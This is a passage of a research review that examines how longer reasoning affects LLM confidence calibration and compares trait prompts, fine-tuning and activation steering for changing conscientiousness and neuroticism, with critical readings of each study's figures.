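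The best reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted 48.7 per cent of the labels correctly. The older, non-reasoning Gemini 1.5 Pro got 45.0 per cent, and three people without climate expertise got 36.2 per cent.

Lacombe and colleagues varied the reasoning budget only for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its accuracy was 41.7 per cent with no reasoning, peaked at 45.0 per cent with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7 per cent at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7 per cent at the maximum of 24,576. The early gain was ten statements, so it could easily be chance. By the researchers' measure, overconfidence in the labels it guessed also rose, from 6 per cent with no reasoning to 21.3 per cent with a budget of 384 tokens.

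The pattern was similar in a second test, on how sure cancer experts are that various substances cause cancer. Overconfidence rose from 15.6 to 35.6 per cent as the reasoning budget grew to 320 tokens, and accuracy fell as soon as the model started reasoning. The paper's conclusion that longer reasoning consistently impairs calibration is still too strong, because the evidence comes from one model, whose accuracy fell and then recovered.

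Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the climate statements from 48.7 to 89.3 per cent. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than extra reasoning. However, the IPCC reports are public and print the confidence label directly after each statement, so the model may have looked up the answers.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates that were harder to look up. One was the percentage of people in Germany who are extremely high in conscientiousness, and others covered health, jobs and pay. For each of 400 questions, the models gave an estimate and a 95 per cent interval, a range that should contain the true value 95 times out of 100.

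The models' intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44 per cent of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Nine of the 11 models could reason at low, medium or high effort, though not all ran at all three levels. Across these nine, more effort produced wider intervals, which express less confidence, but these weren't significantly more likely to contain the true value. The choice of model mattered more, as Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with 9.5 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

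Unanswered questions make it hard to compare low and high effort. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model used up its budget and gave no usable answer to 88.8 per cent of the questions. Its typical error on the rest was 5.9 per cent, compared with 24.2 per cent at high effort, when it answered every question. The few questions it answered at low effort were probably easier, so the higher error at high effort may not mean that longer reasoning made it less accurate.

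Web search made performance worse overall in a small additional test. The contrast with the climate result is less surprising given that Hobor and colleagues chose statistics that didn't appear directly in published sources.

They also corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to decide how wide an interval should be. They set aside 30 per cent of the answers and divided each error by the width of the model's interval. From these ratios they chose a multiplier q large enough to cover about 95 per cent of the errors, then calculated new intervals for the other answers:

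new interval = estimate ± q × original width

If q is 2, an estimate of 45 with an interval from 40 to 50 gets a corrected interval from 25 to 65. The corrected intervals came close to the 95 per cent target for most combinations of model, effort and topic.

Hiremath and Hiremath also ran an experiment, but it provides weak evidence. They wrote 47 trick questions and used four prompts to vary how much Llama 3.1 8B reasoned. They tested a larger model only without reasoning. Just 42 per cent of all responses contained a usable answer and confidence figure.

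| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 49.3 points | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 24.9 points | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 33.6 points | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 24.5 points | 0.015 |

The figures in the table can't all be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so with heavy reasoning it must be at least 0.245, but the table gives 0.015. The other three rows have the same problem. If the accuracy and confidence figures are correct, heavy reasoning halved the model's overconfidence, which is the opposite of what the paper's title suggests.

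### Phrases that go with high confidence

In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) tried to trace overconfidence to particular words in the reasoning. They collected reasoning from nine models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They added "So, the answer is" to each response and measured the probability of the option the model chose. They then used regression to estimate which words and short phrases were associated with higher or lower probabilities.

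In a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, "wait", "hmm" and "sure" were associated with higher confidence, and "perhaps" and "mistake" with lower confidence. The same phrase could have different effects in different models, so Ozaki and colleagues couldn't identify any that consistently raised or lowered confidence.

Each model then answered again with an instruction to avoid the five phrases most associated with high confidence. ECE fell in seven of the nine models. In the Llama model it fell from 0.245 to 0.079, but accuracy also fell, from 62.0 to 25.1 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. That contradicts the paper's claim that suppressing the phrases doesn't reduce performance. But in Qwen3, ECE fell from 0.198 to 0.166 and accuracy rose from 75.9 to 82.6 per cent.

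Telling models to use the confident phrases should have raised ECE, but ECE fell in five of the nine models, which casts doubt on the explanation. Qwen3's ECE was 0.167, almost the same as when it avoided the phrases. Answering again under a new prompt may have changed the results more than the phrases did. Because the study measured internal probabilities, it doesn't show whether avoiding these phrases would change the confidence a model states.

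### Evidence that reasoning improves calibration

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the stated confidence of six reasoning models with that of ordinary models from the same families on six sets of questions. Each model worked through the question, assessed its confidence and chose one of ten levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

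The published tables give identical results for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, so one set is probably a copying error. Leaving out either model still gives 27 out of 30.

Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain why reasoning models are better calibrated. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart (57 per cent compared with 64) but had a lower expected calibration error, or ECE (0.209 compared with 0.246). Michael and colleagues also found much lower ECE in reasoning models on their life expectancy test.

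Yoon and colleagues then interrupted the reasoning at regular points and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models generally became better calibrated as their reasoning continued. The ordinary models showed no consistent improvement, and some got worse. All the models had instructions to reason step by step, so prompting an ordinary model for steps may not improve its calibration.

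To see which parts of the reasoning helped, the researchers had GPT-4.1 remove two kinds of text from one model's reasoning. They removed the model's closing assessment of its confidence themselves. The model then answered again using the remaining reasoning.

| Reasoning the model received | ECE on TriviaQA | ECE on NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Without the assessment of its confidence | 0.063 | 0.187 |
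| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.359 |

Removing the alternatives left only the steps that supported the final answer. Accuracy barely changed, but the model was about as badly calibrated as it was with no reasoning. This fits the early-commitment explanation, in which one-sided reasoning causes overconfidence. In one example, a model's confidence in the answer "Cleisthenes" fell when it considered Pericles and rose again once it had ruled him out.

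Removing expressions of doubt also made the model overconfident. Training a model to leave out "maybe" and "I think" so that it sounds less anxious could therefore damage its calibration.

Ordinary models can learn the more useful kind of reasoning from a prompt. Yoon and colleagues gave three ordinary models a prompt with three worked examples in which a reasoning model considered alternatives and checked itself. ECE fell for all three models on both sets of factual questions. GLM-4 had the largest improvement on TriviaQA, from 0.150 to 0.029.

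### Why the results differ

The studies that compared different kinds or amounts of reasoning didn't all measure the same thing.

| Study | Measure of confidence | Comparison | Result with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Stated confidence in the model's own answer | Reasoning models and ordinary models | Usually better calibrated |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Guesses at experts' confidence | Different budgets for one model | More overconfident, with uneven accuracy |
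| Hobor and colleagues | 95 per cent intervals | Low, medium and high effort | Wider intervals, but no clear gain in calibration |
| Welch and colleagues | Internal probability of the answer | With and without step-by-step prompting | Higher probability for right and wrong answers |

The effect of longer reasoning depends on the task because a model can reason only from what it already knows. On a trivia question, it may know enough about two candidates to rule one out. When it estimates an obscure health statistic, it has less knowledge to check its answer against and may just elaborate on a bad guess. Wan and colleagues found that the effect on accuracy also varied by task. Step-by-step prompting raised Mistral-7B's score on algebra questions from 21.7 to 34.3 per cent but slightly lowered its score on common-sense questions.

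The effect of longer reasoning also depends on the kind of model. Yoon and colleagues found that calibration improved during reasoning in models trained to explore and backtrack, but not in ordinary models prompted to write out steps. Reasoning training doesn't guarantee better calibration, though. Welch and colleagues tested one reasoning-trained model and found that its internal probabilities were even less reliable than those of its prompted counterpart.

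The results on reasoning budgets conflict less than they seem to. Yoon and colleagues compared types of model, and when they forced reasoning models to continue by adding "Wait", calibration didn't reliably improve further. Some reasoning may therefore help a model judge its answer, while more may add little or do harm. The best budget for accuracy may not be the best for calibration.

A model's confidence also depends on how researchers measure it. The internal probability of an answer rises when the answer already appears in the reasoning, while asking the model separately whether the answer is correct gives it a chance to reconsider. Even then, the surrounding text affects its confidence. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave a model the same partial reasoning with and without additional context and asked for its confidence. On average, the model was less confident without the extra context.

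### Using both methods together

A correction that works for direct answers may fail when the model reasons at length. Suppose the developer of the model in the opening example subtracts 10 points from every confidence figure. For direct answers, average confidence falls from 70 to 60 per cent, which matches accuracy. With longer reasoning, it falls from 85 to 75 per cent, but accuracy is 65 per cent, so the model is still 10 points overconfident.

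If longer reasoning had instead improved calibration, so that the model stated 66 per cent and was right 65 per cent of the time, the same 10-point subtraction would make it nine points underconfident. The developer therefore needs to measure calibration again after changing the reasoning budget. This also applies to CALIBER, which trains the confidence a model states after reasoning, because a different budget could change the kind of reasoning that comes before the confidence statement.

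A model's tone is an unreliable sign of whether longer reasoning has improved its calibration. A model that has reasoned its way to a wrong answer may express less doubt and sound calmer. A better-calibrated model may sound more worried if the user can see its reasoning, because considering alternatives often involves writing "maybe" or "wait". Nyandwi and colleagues found that calibrated confidence was among the behaviours most strongly associated with right answers, but that training models to reason mainly increased other behaviours, including expressions of doubt.

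The results from Yoon and colleagues suggest a prompt that might serve both proposals better than "think step by step":

> Give two or three possible answers and the strongest evidence against each. Then choose one and state how likely it is to be correct, from 0 to 100 per cent.

Looking for evidence against an answer is a form of checking that makes one-sided reasoning less likely. Yoon and colleagues used worked examples rather than an instruction to do this, so the instruction alone may have a smaller effect. The instruction also can't supply knowledge the model lacks, and a model with a strong initial belief might list weak alternatives just to dismiss them.

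## How direct trait steering compares

A developer who wants a careful, calm model can target those traits directly instead of relying on reasoning or calibration to produce them. The developer can tell the model which traits to display, train it on text that displays them, or change its internal activations while it runs. These methods can change trait scores a lot, but they often reduce accuracy or change behaviour the developer meant to leave alone.

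Nobody appears to have tested direct trait steering methods side by side with step-by-step prompting or calibration, so the comparison has to combine separate experiments. Most of those experiments used models that are now several generations old.

### Training on text that displays a trait

For *BIG5-CHAT*, Li and colleagues started with 846,304 Facebook posts, each labelled with its author's Big Five scores. They trained five models on the posts, one per trait, to write like people who score high or low on it. Each trait model then worked together with an ordinary language model to write replies in 10,000 everyday social situations. For every possible next word fragment, the program added the two models' scores:

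combined score = ordinary model's score + γ × trait model's score

A larger γ gives the trait more influence. The resulting dataset has 100,000 short dialogues, with 10,000 high and 10,000 low examples of each trait. Li and colleagues used it to train two Llama 3 models, either by imitation or by DPO, where the less preferred reply showed the opposite trait level.

Training changed questionnaire scores only slightly more than a trait prompt did. With the 70-billion-parameter model, prompts for high and low conscientiousness produced Big Five Inventory scores of 5.0 and 1.6, while imitation training produced 5.0 and 1.4. Training had a clearer advantage in lowering neuroticism, reducing the score to 1.1, while the prompt reduced it to 1.6. The trained models also received an instruction naming the trait and its level, so their scores reflect both training and prompting.

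A score on one questionnaire is weak evidence that training has changed a trait. After DPO training towards low neuroticism, the smaller model scored 1.1 on the Big Five Inventory, but its score on a longer questionnaire was 3.7, up from 3.0 before any treatment.

Li and colleagues also tested reasoning, including mathematics, common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions. The untreated 70-billion-parameter model averaged 54.5 per cent.

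| Method | High conscientiousness | Low conscientiousness | High neuroticism | Low neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait prompt | 47.9% | 41.9% | 42.0% | 54.7% |
| Imitation training | 60.9% | 56.9% | 58.7% | 61.2% |
| DPO training | 53.1% | 42.2% | 36.9% | 57.5% |

With every method, the model reasoned better when steered towards high rather than low conscientiousness, and towards low rather than high neuroticism. Li and colleagues point out that this resembles findings in people.

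But the trait can't explain most of the improvement over the untreated model, because imitation training raised the average even when it taught the model to sound careless or anxious. Most of the gain came from common-sense questions, where the untreated model scored 53.7 per cent and every imitation-trained version scored at least 73 per cent. For the high-conscientiousness version, those questions account for about five of the six points gained. The training may have taught the model something useful about answering these questions, whichever trait the dialogues displayed.

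The high-conscientiousness prompt lowered the average score from 54.5 to 47.9 per cent. On general knowledge and graduate-level science, the model's score fell from 54.0 to 36.2 per cent, below the 42.6 per cent it got with the low-conscientiousness prompt.

### Telling the model which trait to display

Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, built trait prompts from lists of adjectives. The low-conscientiousness prompt included "extremely messy", "extremely irresponsible" and "extremely lazy". Prompts for low, medium and high levels of a trait reliably moved models' scores towards 1, 3 and 5 on a five-point personality questionnaire.

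The researchers then gave the models standard tests of knowledge, truthfulness and moral judgement. Raising conscientiousness improved scores on ETHICS-Deontology, a set of multiple-choice questions about moral duties, by 3.5 percentage points for GPT-4 and 6.9 for Llama-3-70B. (The list of models includes GPT-4.1, so they probably tested that version.) Llama 4 did slightly worse.

Lowering conscientiousness did far more damage. All three models lost 20 to 40 points on safety tests and did much worse on general knowledge. Assistants already score high on conscientiousness, which may partly explain the difference. The prompt for low conscientiousness is also close to an instruction to do bad work, so some of the loss may just be the models following instructions.

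Raising neuroticism lowered Llama-3-70B's score on everyday moral judgements by 10.5 points but had a much smaller effect on GPT-4. A prompt that combined high neuroticism with low agreeableness and low conscientiousness lowered GPT-4's score by 26.4 points on the same test but by less than 3 points on general knowledge. This small loss is hard to reconcile with the large loss of general knowledge from low conscientiousness alone.

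Fitz and colleagues used only one style of prompt and acknowledge that small changes in wording could greatly change the results. The gains of 3.5 and 6.9 points could easily depend on the adjectives they chose. These results are useful as history, but they are weak evidence of how a current model would respond.

The ETHICS questions also test moral judgement, so a higher score doesn't mean a model would check an invoice or finish a long report. Evidence from other behaviour is less encouraging. *The Personality Illusion* found that a prompt for discipline raised self-reported conscientiousness without changing risk-taking. In the passage-rating study, high-conscientiousness prompts tended to make models surer of their wrong answers. A 2026 study of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, found that traits other than agreeableness had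 little effect.

### Changing the activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word fragment. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to these numbers while the model runs. To find a direction for conscientiousness, a researcher can collect the activations for careful and careless examples, average each group and subtract:

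v = average activation for careful examples − average activation for careless examples

The researcher usually scales v to a length of 1, then adds it to the activation h at a chosen layer:

new h = h + c × v

The number c sets the strength. A positive c pushes the model towards the careful examples and a negative c pushes it towards the careless ones.

This example uses activations of two numbers, although real ones contain thousands. If the careful examples average (5, 6) and the careless ones average (2, 2), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). With a strength of c = 5, steering changes an activation of (4, 1) to (7, 5). Steering doesn't change the model's weights, and setting c to zero restores its normal behaviour.

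Choosing c is difficult. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20 and used GPT-4.1 as the judge. As the strength increased, the target behaviour usually became more pronounced, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded, while the replies steadily became less coherent and less relevant to the question.

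For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 for displaying the intended trait, slightly higher than the 87.9 for a trait prompt on the same model. Across all 50 behaviours, however, steering averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompts. Those averages cover all the trials, apparently including steering strengths well above the best one, so they probably exaggerate how much a well-chosen strength reduces relevance and coherence.

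Bas and Novak also found that steering did not work better when the positive and negative examples were further apart. The correlation across the 50 behaviours was −0.045, effectively zero, so this distance does not help identify good directions. Using more examples did help, at least for the behaviour they plotted, because the model tolerated stronger steering.

### Three direct methods on the same model

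Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, compared prompting, training and steering on a small model, Gemma 2 2B. For prompting, they gave the model examples of all five traits before asking for one. The training adjusted a small set of added weights, and the steering used directions like the one described above. A separate classifier scored how strongly the replies displayed the trait, from 0 to 1. The table shows changes from the untreated model, with general knowledge in percentage points.

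| Method | Conscientiousness: trait display | Conscientiousness: knowledge | Neuroticism: trait display | Neuroticism: knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | +0.81 | −7 | +0.97 | −8 |
| Training | +0.78 | +1 | +0.95 | −15 |
| Activation steering | +0.29 | −43 | +0.50 | −25 |

Steering produced the smallest change in each trait and the largest loss of knowledge. A 43-point drop would put most models of this size below chance on a four-option test, so many of the steered answers were probably unusable. These results don't fit well with the paper's description of steering as competitive with the other methods.

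Handa and colleagues required step-by-step reasoning in all the benchmark tests. Reasoning didn't protect the model from the effects of steering. A model steered towards conscientiousness lost most accuracy on tasks where it was supposed to work through the steps.

Steering also had side effects on social bias. On a test of stereotyping, steering towards conscientiousness moved the score 22 points in the stereotyped direction, while steering towards neuroticism moved it 30 points the other way. The corresponding prompts moved it by only 1 and 7 points.

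Model size may matter a lot. On Llama 3 8B, prompts and training produced equally strong displays of both traits but changed general knowledge scores by no more than four points. Handa and colleagues didn't steer that model. They also ran each benchmark only once, and their test of AI assistant tasks had 53 questions, so a four-point change on it amounts to two questions.

None of the methods was used to make the model less neurotic. The comparison shows how easily a model can be made to sound anxious, but it gives no evidence about making one calmer, which the second proposal requires.

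### Directions taken from written reasons

The examples used to calculate a direction can differ in more than the intended trait. Careless replies may also be shorter or ruder, and the direction will include those differences. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, tried to isolate the behaviour by using written reasons instead of final responses.

They began with 3,200 scenarios covering 20 patterns of behaviour. Three are the conscientiousness facets of the BFI-2. None of the 20 is a standard measure of neuroticism, and the closest is negative urgency, the tendency to act rashly when upset. Each scenario offers two reasonable courses of action, so the model can't simply pick the one that makes it look good.

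The scenarios also place the model in four settings: choosing for itself, giving everyday advice, recommending how to do a task, and carrying out the task. For each pattern, Liu and colleagues compared the model's score on a matching questionnaire with how often it chose the high-trait option.

The average gap between self-report and behaviour was 22.7 percentage points, and a fifth of the comparisons differed by at least 40 points. Part of the gap may come from the scores' different units. A questionnaire score measures how strongly a model agrees with a statement, while the behaviour score measures how often it picks an option, and a model with a mild preference could pick the same option every time.

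The largest gap, 47.5 points, was for negative urgency. Models often described themselves as more impulsive when upset than their choices suggested. The bias towards flattering answers can't explain this, because it would make them describe themselves as less impulsive. A high score on a questionnaire about emotional impulses could therefore overstate how erratically a model behaves.

The behaviour scores were repeatable within each setting, with an average correlation of 0.933 between the profiles from two halves of the scenarios. Profiles were less alike across settings. The correlation was 0.89 between the two kinds of advice but only 0.63 between the model choosing for itself and carrying out a task. For a typical pattern, scores in the highest and lowest of the four settings differed by 23.4 points. This adds to the doubts about TRAIT, which tests only advice.

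To find their steering directions, which they call behavioural mode axes, Liu and colleagues wrote a pair of texts for each scenario, one for each course of action. In one version the texts were final responses, and in the other they were rationales explaining why that course was attractive. The calculation was the same in both cases:

v = average over scenarios of (activation for low-trait text − activation for high-trait text)

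A positive steering strength pushed the model towards the low-trait option. On average across seven models and all 20 patterns, steering with the rationale-based directions raised the rate at which models chose the target option from 21.3 per cent to 82.7 per cent at one end of the strength range and lowered it to 9.6 per cent at the other. Directions taken from scenarios where the model chose for itself also worked in the other settings, but the effect was smaller when the model had to carry out a task.

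Only about 0.1 per cent of the answers were unreadable, far fewer than the damage in the Gemma comparison would suggest. This is partly because the researchers first looked for layers and strengths that kept unreadable answers below 1 per cent. A readable choice between two options also doesn't show that the model could still solve a mathematics problem.

One scenario shows why the source of the direction matters. Llama 3.1 8B has to decide what to do with six bags of groceries mixed up on a kitchen counter and floor. Without steering, it chose the organized option. Steering with either direction made it leave the groceries in their bags. With the direction taken from rationales, it called this "more spontaneous and flexible", but with the direction taken from responses, it wrote that it was "not really in the mood to unpack everything".

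Liu and colleagues call this trait drift. The model makes the intended choice but displays a different trait, here apathy instead of flexibility. They describe similar problems with other patterns, such as reluctance to do tedious work turning into general laziness. The two kinds of direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated.

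### What the written reasons imply for step-by-step prompting

The result isn't evidence for the first proposal, although both involve written reasoning, because the experiment didn't compare a model that reasoned before acting with one that acted straight away. Liu and colleagues constructed the rationales for the experiment and used them only to calculate a direction. The models didn't write them while solving a problem.

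The rationales also supported either option equally well. A direction taken from reasons to leave the groceries in their bags made the model less organized. If a model's own reasoning works in a similar way, writing out steps would make it more careful only when the steps contain reasons for taking care, which the instruction "Think step by step" doesn't supply.

The study suggests that reasons carry information about behaviour that the final response may not show, so researchers could use them to look for the effect the first proposal predicts. They could measure how far a model's activations point along the organization direction with and without a step-by-step prompt. They would also need to check whether any change goes with better work, because a change in the activations alone wouldn't be enough to show the effect.

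### Steering a single feature

A sparse autoencoder can also separate a trait from whatever accompanies it. It is a small neural network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Each feature tends to respond to one recognizable idea, so a researcher can steer with a single feature instead of a direction that mixes several ideas.

In *From Representations to Behaviors*, researchers at Peking University and the Beijing Institute of Technology looked for such features in an 8-billion-parameter Llama reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For each trait, they compared 500 pairs of reactions to the same situations and kept features that were active much more often for one side than the other. They then steered the model with these features and chose one whose effect matched the trait.

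The main test was TRAIT, and this time the model wrote its reasoning before choosing a piece of advice. Without steering, 95.9 per cent of the model's answers were valid, and in 21.2 per cent of those it chose advice typical of high neuroticism. The comparison below includes a trait prompt and a direction calculated from average activations.

| Method | Neurotic advice when raised | Valid answers when raised | Neurotic advice when lowered | Valid answers when lowered |
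|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single feature | 44.1% | 96.1% | 10.2% | 94.4% |
| Average direction | 92.9% | 14.1% | 12.7% | 28.3% |
| Trait prompt | 22.1% | 96.9% | 12.6% | 98.3% |

The average direction produced the highest neuroticism score in the table, but only about one in seven of its answers was coherent and followed the instructions. Reporting trait scores without the share of valid answers could therefore make a broken model look successfully steered.

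The single feature had its clearest advantage in making the model more neurotic. Lowering neuroticism matters more for the second proposal, and the ordinary trait prompt did that almost as well while keeping more answers valid. This weakens the case for a more complicated method, at least for this kind of advice.

Steering for conscientiousness had less room to increase careful advice, which started at 87.0 per cent. The feature raised it to 90.4 per cent, while the prompt for high conscientiousness lowered it slightly, to 86.1 per cent.

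The features also changed behaviour beyond the intended trait. On a test of social skills, *From Representations to Behaviors* reports that the neuroticism feature weakened rule-following and goal pursuit but improved creative skill and the capacity for warmth. Lowering neuroticism might therefore make a model more disciplined but less warm. The test scored answers to social scenarios, so it doesn't show whether users would notice the difference. Neither this test nor TRAIT counts apologies or expressions of distress.

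The earlier paper *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) comes from the same three researchers and uses the same model, library of features and two tests, so it doesn't independently confirm these results. Both papers define steering strength with the same formula and describe effective steering with little loss of valid answers, but the earlier one uses a strength of 5 and the later one a strength of 1. The papers should count as one source until another group repeats the work, preferably on a different model.

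### Strength, side effects and cost

Trait scores from these studies aren't on a common scale, so the methods can't be ranked by a single number. The methods differ in what they have been shown to change and in what a developer needs to use them.

| Method | Evidence of a change in traits | Main side effects | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | No direct test; mixed effects on following instructions | Longer answers and more slips on exact form | One sentence, plus extra text in each answer |
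| Calibration | No direct test | More stated doubt if the model was overconfident | Questions with known answers, and sometimes training |
| Trait prompt | Large changes in self-report, with smaller or uneven changes in tasks | Lower accuracy in some models, and changes in confidence | One instruction |
| Training on trait-laden text | Large changes in self-report and writing | Depend heavily on the training text and method | Thousands of examples, computing time and access to the model's weights |
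| Activation steering | From weak to very strong, depending on the model and direction | Incoherent or irrelevant answers if the strength is wrong | Access to activations, and a search for a good layer and strength |

Trait prompts are the easiest direct method to use and the only one available to an ordinary user of a closed model. Their effect may fade in a long conversation, as it did with the ADHD personas. Activation steering applies the same push at every word fragment, so its effect might last longer, but these experiments didn't test long conversations. Steering adds little computation once the direction is known, but finding a direction that works can take much more effort because the best layer and strength vary between models and traits.

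Training makes sense when a developer wants a lasting change and knows exactly what text to encourage. The calm replies that Soligo and colleagues used to train Gemma illustrate the second proposal better than the Facebook-based dialogues do, because the replies targeted distress after rejection rather than the whole trait of neuroticism.

An advantage of the indirect methods is that they may be useful even if they don't change the model's personality. Calibration may give the user more accurate confidence figures without changing the model's tone, and step-by-step prompting may help with a difficult calculation without making the model more conscientious in general. With a trait prompt or a steering direction, the developer has to check separately that the model still gives good answers, because a model can display the trait and answer badly.
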